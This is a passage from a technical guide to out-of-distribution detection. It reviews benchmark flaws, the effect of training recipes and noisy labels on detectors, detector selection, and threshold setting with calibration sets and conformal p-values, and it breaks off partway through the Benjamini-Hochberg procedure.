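Two choices limit these conclusions. Each method used the settings from its original paper, which may partly explain the poor results for KNN distance across 13 networks. ImageNet-OOD also contains no animals or plants, so it can't measure how well a detector flags new species. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports better results for the maximum logit and energy, which tended to do best over five training runs on small datasets and remained promising on ImageNet. But the paper's new classes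 for ImageNet come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which includes SSB-hard and has its own problems.

### Known objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the common OOD datasets for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as ID if any of the 1,000 known classes was visible in it.

| OOD dataset | Share of images that show a known class |
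|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole class overlaps, as when Places has "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases an object from a known class appears incidentally, like the oranges in the background of one photograph of a flying fox, a kind of bat. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so this counted as a failure to detect an OOD image. A ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the photograph "squirrel monkey", but with low confidence, so this counted as a success.

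These images limit the AUROC that even a perfect detector can achieve. It would score the contaminated 41.6% of SSB-hard like ordinary ID images, so it would rank them as more OOD than an ID image only half the time. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + 20.8%, or about 79%. Since SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet, the ceiling for the average is about 90%. OpenOOD uses 980 of the 1,000 SSB-hard classes, so its version may be slightly cleaner.

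Even after four plainly overlapping classes are removed from Textures, 20% of its images show known objects, so a detector that perfectly separated new classes from known ones would score only 90%. Yet in tests by Hassan and colleagues with the ResNet-50, ASH-S scored 97.6% and KNN distance 96.1%. Both must therefore have flagged many pictures of known classes, probably because close-ups of surfaces look unlike ordinary ImageNet photographs. KNN distance's good results on Textures may reflect its sensitivity to style more than its ability to recognise new classes.

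Removing the contaminated images can also change the gap between methods. On Species, a dataset of animals, plants and fungi, removing them lowered a transformer's FPR95 by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for Mahalanobis distance.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO in response to these faults. They inspected every image and sorted them into 64 classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance was the best method or close to it for most networks they tested, while KNN distance often failed to beat MSP. Performance differed greatly between classes, which the averages did not show. Their best detector, Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained transformer, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble the known class "sea lion", and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels.

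They also built the 17 tests with simple artificial images that Müller and Hein later used. Some of these images are plain black, white or grey, like the output of a broken or covered camera. A method fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%. ViM and both Mahalanobis distances each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black image, while MSP accepted none. Newer papers have adopted the cleaner collections. For example, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists both NINCO and ImageNet-OOD among its evaluation data.

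### How the choice of test data can decide the winner

ODIN looked far better than MSP in its original paper, where Liang and colleagues chose its settings on images from the OOD test datasets. In OpenOOD it trails MSP by 5.2 points on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 and by 2.8 points on far-OOD data. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings for OpenOOD on separate validation images. They also left out two sets of resized images from the ODIN paper because visible artefacts made them trivial to detect, which could be another reason.

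Some of these easy datasets remain in use. Hassan and colleagues, for example, include LSUN-Resize in their CIFAR-10 average. With one network, their method has an FPR95 of 1.6% on that dataset and 29.8% on photographs of places. An average over both makes the method look more reliable than it is on the harder images.

ImageNet-O has the opposite problem. Its creators selected images on which a ResNet-50 made wrong predictions with high confidence, so MSP is bound to do badly on a ResNet-50. In the near-OOD tests by Hassan and colleagues, MSP averaged 76.0% on SSB-hard and NINCO, compared with 68.1% for KNN distance. Adding ImageNet-O, where MSP scored 28.6%, lowered MSP's average to 60.2% and raised KNN's to 72.5%.

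### Medical benchmarks

Results on everyday photographs may not hold for specialised images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) tests detectors on three medical tasks: recognising dividing cells in tissue, identifying surgical instruments in video, and distinguishing brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The table groups the methods by the kind of information they use and gives the average AUROC for each group.

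| Information used | Tissue cells | Surgical instruments | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings or other internal features | 66.1% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| Features and class outputs | 57.2% | 50.7% | 69.9% |
| Class outputs only | 55.8% | 49.5% | 52.1% |

Scores from the class outputs were close to chance on all three tasks, much worse than MSP did on ImageNet. Much of the OOD data also differs in scanner, staining or species, which may give feature-based scores an advantage unrelated to the diagnosis. The ID test sets have only 181 to 427 examples, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

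The benchmark's data preparation is worth copying. It takes the surgical frames in the training, validation and test sets from different videos, so nearly identical frames don't appear in more than one set. It also crops the black borders from many OOD videos, because a detector could otherwise use the borders to identify them.

Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, compared 40 existing detectors with a new one. The classifier distinguished two common types of lung cancer, and the OOD slides showed other cancers. With one embedding per slide, MSP and KNN distance had similar AUROCs, but Mahalanobis distance was much better:

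| OOD slides | MSP | KNN distance | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain cancer | 77.5% | 78.4% | 94.9% |
| Colon cancer | 77.9% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Breast cancer | 78.1% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 80.9% | 80.9% | 91.1% |

This ranking is the reverse of the one for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where Mahalanobis distance came last of the three. The ranking also depended on the embedding. When Kahya and colleagues combined the embeddings of small patches into one embedding for the slide, Mahalanobis distance fell to 61.8% on pancreatic cancer, below MSP's 64.4%.

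Unfamiliar lung tissue was harder to detect than cancer from other organs. With the slide embeddings, Mahalanobis distance scored 72% and 74% on two groups of non-cancerous lung conditions and 80% on rare lung cancers. The new detector scored 98%, 97% and 87% on the same groups, but it relies on a general model trained on images and text, and it compares each slide with the names of the known cancers and one example of each. The older methods may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers ran them on a ResNet-18 that took a list of embedding values as its "image".

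### A test for a deployer's own classifier

Since rankings change with the network and the data, a deployer should compare a few scores on the classifier that will run in production. The benchmarks above suggest the following procedure:

1. Choose the baselines. Start with MSP, with and without temperature scaling, entropy and GEN. Add the maximum logit if the logits are available, and KNN distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings if the embeddings are. ReAct and ASH are worth trying mainly on older convolutional networks such as ResNets.
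2. Collect held-out ID data from the same source as the real inputs. Split it by patient, video or camera if several examples come from each. Keep a separate set of known classes under conditions the classifier should handle, such as a new camera or poor light.
3. Collect several kinds of OOD data. The most useful are real inputs that people have already rejected, followed by classes that resemble the known ones. Add some unrelated inputs and simple failures such as black images, blank documents or noise.
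4. Look through a random sample of each OOD set for known classes. If an inspection of 400 examples finds many, clean the whole set. Give ID and OOD inputs the same cropping, resizing and file compression, so that the detector can't separate them by format.
5. Fix every setting before the test. If a method needs OOD examples for tuning, use classes that don't appear in the test. Hassan and colleagues avoid real OOD data by adding random noise to ID validation images, but settings that work for noise may not be the best ones for similar-looking classes.
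6. Report AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set separately, along with the worst results for individual classes. Count failures on the simple inputs instead of averaging them with the rest. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ID inputs, also report how many inputs from the changed conditions the detector flags.

If the detector is also meant to catch wrong predictions, the deployer should run a second comparison that counts misclassified ID inputs among those to flag. MSP may perform best in this comparison even if it doesn't in the first.

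One training run is enough to choose a detector for a classifier that will stay fixed, because the detector will only be used with that network. A team that retrains regularly should repeat the comparison on at least three separately trained networks, as Zhang and colleagues did for their smaller datasets, or five, as in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*.

The size of the test sets limits how precisely detectors can be compared. If a detector accepts 20% of 400 independent OOD examples, the standard error of that rate is 2 percentage points. With 50 examples, it is almost 6. To check whether one detector reliably beats another, the deployer can resample the test examples with replacement, perhaps 1,000 times, and recompute the difference between their scores each time. If neither is reliably better, the deployer can choose the one that is simpler to run.

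## How the classifier's training changes which score works

Researchers often assume that a more accurate classifier is also better at detecting OOD inputs. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), a common source for this claim, reports a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and detection performance across four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv later saw the same trend for MSP across many pretrained networks. In Kuan and Mueller's CIFAR tests, Swin also detected OOD inputs better than the less accurate ResNet-50 with every common score.

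However, comparisons across different networks don't separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of size and architecture. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* trained a single architecture, ResNet-18, in several ways and concluded that the correlation may not hold for OOD detection.

### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Some used adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered to fool it. Others used stronger image augmentation, self-supervised pretraining or modern recipes tuned for accuracy. The eight OOD sets included the usual near-OOD and far-OOD collections, as well as digits, clothing and simple artificial images.

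AUROC, averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, rose with accuracy and then fell. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.38 for networks up to the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, −0.08 from that accuracy upward, and 0.04 over all 56 networks. The fall is real but very weak, and the average AUROC of networks with almost equal accuracy can differ far more than this trend would suggest.

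| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| Same code, images not altered | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| timm A3 recipe | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 recipe | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Networks trained with AutoAugment and the A3 recipe have the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 10 points. The most accurate network, TorchVision 2, has no higher an AUROC than one that misclassifies almost half its images. Calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match accuracy, predicts AUROC hardly better than accuracy does. Its weak relationship with AUROC comes almost entirely from the adversarially trained networks.

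Results varied across the 21 detectors included in the average. On the most accurate networks, ReAct and SCALE lost a lot of detection performance, GEN lost almost none and KL matching lost none. GRAM was also stable. It measures how strongly features occur together at several layers and compares the results with the ranges seen in training.

### The pairing of classifier and detector

Krumpl and colleagues also divided the variance in AUROC by source. The category of OOD data accounted for 34%, the pairing of classifier and detector for 21%, the classifier alone for 10%, and the detector alone for only 7%. A detector's average performance is therefore a weak guide to how well it will work on a particular classifier. When they left out near-OOD data, on which nearly all detectors struggle, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

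They then ranked the detectors from 1 to 21 on each network. SCALE had the best average rank at 5.2, followed by GRAM at 6.5, while MSP, temperature scaling and KL matching were among the lower-ranked methods. Average rank doesn't show how badly a detector fails. SCALE, ASH and ReAct were the best or nearly the best on the ordinary ResNet-50, which researchers usually use to develop such methods, but were sometimes mediocre on other networks. GRAM and fDBD (a score based on distances to the boundaries between classes) lost only about 2% on average relative to the ordinary network.

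The ranking may also overstate how well SCALE and ASH perform, because Krumpl and colleagues re-tuned both methods' settings for each classifier on a validation set that included OOD images. MSP and GRAM had no settings to tune.

### What MixUp and label smoothing do to the logits

In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the correct logit's lead over the others grows. With 1,000 classes, label smoothing of 0.1 lowers that target to 90.01% and raises the target for each other class from 0 to 0.01%. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit leads each of the others by log(0.9001 / 0.0001), or about 9.1, and a larger lead raises the loss.

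MixUp blends two training images and their labels. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the best logit for "cat" is only log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, higher than the logit for "dog". CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the area. All three techniques discourage extreme logits on familiar images, but some detectors use those logits to tell familiar images from OOD ones.

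Krumpl and colleagues found matching changes in the embeddings. MixUp made them shorter and less varied, and CutMix had a slightly stronger effect. The TorchVision 2 recipe, which combines both with label smoothing and other changes, drastically reduced their length and variance and made values close to zero more than 100 times as common. The table gives FPR95 with plants from iNaturalist as OOD data.

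| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

(These figures probably use the OOD-positive version of FPR95, because Krumpl and colleagues ran the tests in OpenOOD's software.)

The newer training recipes change the pattern of large activations that ReAct caps, so capping no longer separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Replacing the ordinary weights with the TorchVision 2 weights raises accuracy by almost five points, but ReAct goes from excellent to nearly useless. That recipe changes several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of ReAct's decline comes from label smoothing.

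KNN distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and GRAM were more robust. Krumpl and colleagues found the same difference in a small test of four vision transformers. One of them, DeiT, was trained with MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing. That training may explain why energy did worse than MSP on DeiT but much better on ViT in tests by Liu, Lochman and Zach.

### Familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong

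A detector may also mistake misclassified ID inputs for OOD inputs. To measure this, Krumpl and colleagues computed AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID images.

| Score | Correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID against OOD | Correct against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN distance | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

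MSP is the best of the three when the classifier is right and by far the worst when it is wrong. The ordinary AUROC is an average of the two, weighted by accuracy:

AUROC = accuracy × AUROC for correct inputs + (1 − accuracy) × AUROC for misclassified inputs

If the values in the table stayed fixed, MSP would have an AUROC of 89.6% and KNN distance 88.9% for a classifier with 95% accuracy. At 75% accuracy, MSP would fall to 85.0% and KNN distance only to 87.8%. The two would tie at an accuracy of about 91%. MSP's AUROC can therefore rise with accuracy because there are fewer misclassified images to confuse with OOD ones, even if MSP gets no better at detecting unfamiliar images.

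Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund had already proposed this explanation in *A noisy elephant in the room*, after testing 20 detectors on 396 small classifiers. Their results were worse. MSP's median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, and only four detectors reached 60%. Many of their classifiers had been trained on wrong labels, which may account for part of the difference. Krumpl and colleagues found that every detector separated misclassified images from OOD images better than chance on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50.

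As with borderline inputs, this confusion matters more for discovering new classes than for sending doubtful predictions to a person. GRAM can't find misclassified images at all, so a team with both goals may need two scores.

### Wrong labels in the training data

The 396 classifiers in the study by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used three small architectures and were trained on clean and mislabelled versions of the same datasets. Some of the wrong labels were real errors, made by crowd workers who relabelled the CIFAR images or taken from the shopping websites that supplied the Clothing1M labels. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC over all detectors and classifiers fell by more than 5%. The table gives each score's AUROC on the classifier where it performed best, so the figures are optimistic.

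| Score | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Energy | 91.3% | 84.9% | 83.0% | 85.2% | 76.3% |
| KNN distance | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

KNN distance does not use labels, so its drop in performance on CIFAR-10 must come from worse embeddings. This drop is still smaller than those of MSP and energy at the 9% level. The scores based on embeddings also did well on the clothing images despite the many wrong labels.

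Random label errors usually harmed out-of-distribution detection more than the same number of errors made by human labelers. People tend to mislabel particular classes and ambiguous images, so the network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident elsewhere. Random errors make it less confident about everything.

With mislabelled training data, stopping at the best validation accuracy, before the network memorised the wrong labels, helped almost every detector. For Mahalanobis distance, class averages from the large mislabelled training set worked better than averages from a small clean set, because the extra examples mattered more than the errors. GRAM did best on ResNet-18 but often fell below 50% on the other two architectures.

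### Other training objectives

Most of the classifiers so far were trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, which raises the probability of the correct class. Genç et al. compared it with three alternatives on ResNet-18 networks, pairing each loss with a score that suits it. Triplet loss, the most different of the three, pulls images of the same class together in the embedding space and pushes images of different classes apart. They paired it with the distance to the nearest training embedding. The last row of the table adds OpenOOD's results for KNN distance on ordinary ResNet-18 networks. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

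| Loss and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 | 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Triplet, nearest neighbour | 88.9 / 92.3 | 77.0 / 80.5 | 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Cross-entropy, KNN distance | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 93.2 |

Triplet loss does slightly better on CIFAR-10 but much worse on ImageNet-200, where it also lowers accuracy from 87% to 68%. KNN distance on an ordinary classifier does better than the triplet network in all six comparisons. The last row comes from separate training runs, but it gives little reason to change the loss just to use distances.

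The benefit of supervised contrastive learning also depends on which score it is paired with. It substantially improved KNN distance in the ImageNet tests by Sun and colleagues. But a ResNet-50 trained this way averaged only 79.0% across the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested, well below most networks of similar accuracy.

### Fine-tuned or pretrained embeddings

Most text classifiers start from a language model pretrained on general text, and a deployer can keep a copy of that model and use its embeddings for OOD detection instead of the classifier's. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) compared the two options for RoBERTa, a common model at the time. The table gives FPR95 before and after fine-tuning with cross-entropy.

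| ID text | OOD text | KNN, pretrained | KNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a logic task | 0% | 41.0% | 0% | 28.5% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 21.0% | 74.1% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News items | New categories, same source | 84.5% | 46.5% | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The pretrained model places texts from different sources in separate clusters, so OOD texts from a different source are easy to detect. Fine-tuning splits the cluster of ID texts into one cluster per class, and OOD texts end up in the gaps between them. When OOD texts come from the same source but belong to new categories, the pretrained embeddings are nearly useless for detecting them because pretraining did not organise the embeddings by the differences between those categories.

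The good results need careful interpretation. For example, both collections of film reviews have the same two classes, positive and negative, so the shift between them is covariate shift, and a sentiment classifier might still classify the SST-2 reviews well.

Longer fine-tuning made distance scores worse even as accuracy improved. In one setup that first continued pretraining on the ID text, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the sentence pairs fell from 95.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten. Training only a new last layer would leave the embeddings intact, but Uppaal and colleagues got poor accuracy that way. Another option is to use the fine-tuned model for the label and the pretrained model for the OOD score, which requires a second forward pass.

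Newer models may make this choice easier. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests two detectors on 59 combinations of pretrained model and task, without fine-tuning or class labels. One is the Mahalanobis distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID embeddings, the term that relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings to measure how typical an input is.

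On older models such as BERT, which detector did better depended on the dataset. On the larger versions of DINOv3, an image model, and Qwen3, a language model, both detectors did well and the gap between them was small. Two detectors are too few to show that the choice of detector stops mattering in general. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data for CIFAR-100, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% on DINOv3, close to the results of fine-tuned transformers. This is a near-OOD test, so good pretrained embeddings can now detect more than a change of source. *ReMaD* (2026) builds both the classifier and the detector from statistics of a large model's embeddings, without fine-tuning or any settings to tune.

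Language models produce an embedding for every token, but most scores need a single vector, so with text one must also choose how to combine the tokens. Uppaal and colleagues used the embedding of the token that marks the start of the text. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, learned how to weight the tokens instead of using a simple average. This cut FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% on a summarisation task but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on translation. They did not test classifiers, but comparing two or three ways of pooling the tokens takes little work.

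### Choosing a detector for a given model

According to *MetaOOD* (2024), most teams choose a detector by trial and error or by rules of thumb, such as picking a popular one. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) shows that this can lead to a very poor choice. It compared nine detectors on everyday photographs and on slides of colorectal tissue, using CLIP as the frozen image model. MSP's AUROC was 87.9% for photographs of plants but 29.9% for unfamiliar tissue types. Energy's AUROC fell from 98.5% to 43.6%, while Mahalanobis distance's fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%. A version of CLIP trained on biomedical images raised every detector's AUROC on tissue, but MSP remained among the weakest.

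Their system, SABRE, uses three language-model agents to pick up to three detectors for each image and combine the scores. It weights each detector by its AUROC on a small labelled sample from the deployment:

weight = 2 × AUROC − 1, or zero if that is negative

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets none. On the tissue slides, an unweighted average of all nine detectors reached 68.6%, and the weighted average reached 78.7%. SABRE reached 76.3% with 2.6 detectors per image. Choosing detectors at random with the same weights reached 76.6% with 2.3, so the agents made no measurable improvement here. The budget counts only calls to detectors and excludes the compute used by the language models, which is likely far more than a Mahalanobis distance requires.

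The labelled sample is the useful part, since even 50 examples were enough to exclude the four detectors that did worse than chance. They are too few to rank detectors with similar scores, because an AUROC of 80% measured on 25 ID and 25 OOD examples has a standard error of about 6 points. The best single detector, at 79.9%, beat every combination in this test. Wisell and Sekeh object that people deploying a system cannot know in advance which detector will be best, but a team with the same sample could choose the one that scores best on it. The sample also contained the same unfamiliar tissue types as the test, and real OOD inputs may differ from those a team has already collected.

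*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) found that a detector's performance can vary widely with the OOD dataset used to tune it. The paper proposes tuning on the classifier's training data alone, which helped detectors with many settings but made little difference to those with few. Without OOD examples, a detector with few settings is the safer choice.

The evidence suggests these starting points:

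| Classifier | Try early | Treat with suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with ordinary training | SCALE, ASH, NNGuide, GEN | Plain Mahalanobis distance |
| MixUp, CutMix or label smoothing | KNN distance, relative Mahalanobis distance, GRAM | ReAct, maximum logit |
| Many wrong training labels | KNN distance, Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
| Text, OOD inputs from other sources | Distances on pretrained embeddings | MSP, energy |
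| Text, new classes from the same source | KNN distance on fine-tuned embeddings | Older pretrained embeddings |
| Frozen CLIP on specialised images | Mahalanobis distance | MSP, energy |

A team can then narrow the list for its own model:

1. Find the training recipe. If nobody recorded it, top probabilities that cluster around 90% on held-out ID images suggest label smoothing.
2. Pick three or four scores from the table and add MSP or entropy as a baseline. If a suitable pretrained model is available, compute the distances on its embeddings as well.
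3. Label 50 to 150 inputs from the deployment, including as many OOD ones as possible, and drop any score whose AUROC is near or below 50%.
4. Run the fuller test from the previous section on the remaining scores. Report AUROC separately for correctly classified and misclassified ID inputs.
5. Repeat the comparison whenever the training recipe changes, even if the new classifier is more accurate.

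## Setting the threshold and running the detector

A score only ranks inputs from typical to atypical. To run a detector, the deployer has to decide how far along that ranking to start flagging. The usual procedure needs only in-distribution data:

1. Collect a calibration set of ID examples that played no part in training and come from the same source as the live inputs.
2. Score them with the code, model and stored data that will run in production.
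3. Choose the share of ID inputs that the detector may flag by mistake, for example 5%.
4. Set the threshold at the matching quantile. With 1,000 calibration examples and a score that is high for OOD inputs, this is roughly the 50th highest score.
5. Flag every new input that scores beyond the threshold.

If low scores suggest OOD, as with MSP and Cleanlab's scores, the threshold is the 5th percentile and the detector flags inputs below it.

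### Why scores on the training data mislead

Some sources set the threshold on the training data instead of a separate calibration set. Cleanlab's tutorial sets its threshold at the 5th percentile of the training examples' scores, aiming for about 5% false alarms. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes the same practice for KNN distance, with thresholds that accept 95% to 99% of the training examples.

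Training examples are misleading for choosing the threshold, as they are for the class confidence averages, because the network usually fits them better than new inputs. Suppose 5% of training examples have an MSP below 0.95, but 15% of new ID inputs do. A threshold of 0.95 then produces three times as many false alarms as planned.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the error in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, thresholds set on training data gave an average rate of 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data gave 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the gap to drift between the training and test data, mainly in how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Overfitting could cause the same pattern without any drift, because averages and variances estimated from a set of examples fit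 those examples best.

Cleanlab's tutorial probably avoids most of this problem because its embeddings come from a network pretrained on other images, and the library excludes each training example's distance to itself. A team that follows the tutorial but uses a classifier fine-tuned on the stored images loses the protection of having a network trained on other images.

### What a fixed percentile leaves open

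DataEval's default threshold, the 95th percentile of the reference scores, may also give more than 5% false alarms, because the stored embeddings come from the same reference data. Even an exact percentile determines only how many ID inputs the detector flags. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that ID data are enough to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, but that balancing false alarms against missed OOD inputs requires OOD data.

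Detectors can miss a large share of OOD inputs at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites miss rates of 60% to 96% at this threshold in the OpenOOD benchmark. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% for CIFAR-10 alone.

One workaround is to use the classifier's mistakes as stand-ins for OOD inputs. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) chose the threshold that best separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out ID data. In every test, this threshold was stricter than the best one for detecting OOD inputs, and detection was usually somewhat worse than with the best threshold but still acceptable. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality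 Prediction* (2025) does something similar for a model that predicts arc weld quality.

This workaround suits MSP, which responds to both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. It makes little sense for GRAM, which did not separate correct from incorrect predictions at all in tests by Krumpl and colleagues. Real OOD examples are better if the team has some, although *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* warns that they may not cover the kinds of input that arrive later.

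### How many flags are right

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 1% are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. It then flags 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs and 70 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 70 of the 565 flagged inputs, or about 12%, are actually OOD.

The table shows what happens to the same detector, with the same threshold, when OOD inputs are rarer or more common.

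| OOD share | False alarms | OOD caught | OOD missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 7 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 495 | 70 | 30 | 12% |
| 10% | 450 | 700 | 300 | 61% |

This effect does not show up in a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. If 1% of inputs are OOD and half of the flags must be right, the detector can flag only 70 ID inputs a day. It would have to accept 99.3% of ID inputs while catching 70% of OOD inputs, which few of the detectors in the earlier benchmarks could do on near-OOD data.

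Whether 12% is good enough depends on how much time the team has for reviews. At two minutes each, 565 reviews a day take about 19 hours. A team with time for only 200 needs a threshold that flags fewer inputs, which means more misses. It seems better to base the threshold on how many reviews the team can do and how much harm a miss would cause than to use the 95% from the research literature.

### Conformal p-values

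The scale of a raw score means little to the person reading it. A conformal p-value replaces the score with a statement of how unusual it is among the calibration scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use this formula:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1)

If 12 of the n = 999 calibration examples have scores at least as extreme as the new input's, p is (12 + 1) / (n + 1), or 0.013. A deployer who tolerates 5% false alarms flags every input with p of at most 0.05, including this one. If the deployer tolerates only 1%, the cutoff is 0.01 and the detector accepts this input.

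For any t, an ID input gets a p-value of t or less with probability at most t. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the 999 calibration examples, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in their joint ranking, so its chance of being among the 13 most extreme is 13 in 1,000. The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input more extreme than all the calibration examples would get a p-value of zero, which no finite sample can justify.

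This argument assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. It fails if the calibration set contains training images or was collected before a change of camera. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats a low p-value as evidence against exchangeability with the calibration data. A low value may therefore reflect a change in the whole stream rather than an oddity of one input.

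The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the score. Even random scores would satisfy it, though they couldn't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. Also, p is not the probability that the input is ID. In the daily example, 88% of the flagged inputs are ID, even though each has a p of at most 0.05.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a deployer might have drawn, but a deployer has only one. For continuous scores, Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the false alarm rate across calibration sets, which is a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1) times the target rate, rounded down. The table shows the range that contains the false alarm rate for 95% of calibration sets.

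| Calibration examples | Target of 5% | Target of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this distribution on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images and measured the false alarm rate each set produced on the other 520,000 or so images. The rates varied around the 10% target almost exactly as the theory predicts.

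A thousand examples are probably enough for a 5% target, but a 1% target needs several thousand. With fewer than 99 examples, p can never be as low as 0.01, so a detector with a 1% target would never flag anything.

A deployer who needs more certainty about the false alarm rate can use a stricter cut-off. With 1,000 calibration examples, flagging only inputs beyond the 41st most extreme score, instead of the 50th, keeps the false alarm rate below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that are valid at every cut-off at once for 90% of calibration sets. With 1,000 examples, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the detector catches fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

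### Limiting the share of wrong flags

A team that reviews flags may care more about how many of them are wrong than about the false alarm rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of wrong flags in a batch, without knowing how many OOD inputs the batch contains:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the m inputs and sort them from lowest to highest.
2. Choose the tolerable share of wrong flags, α.
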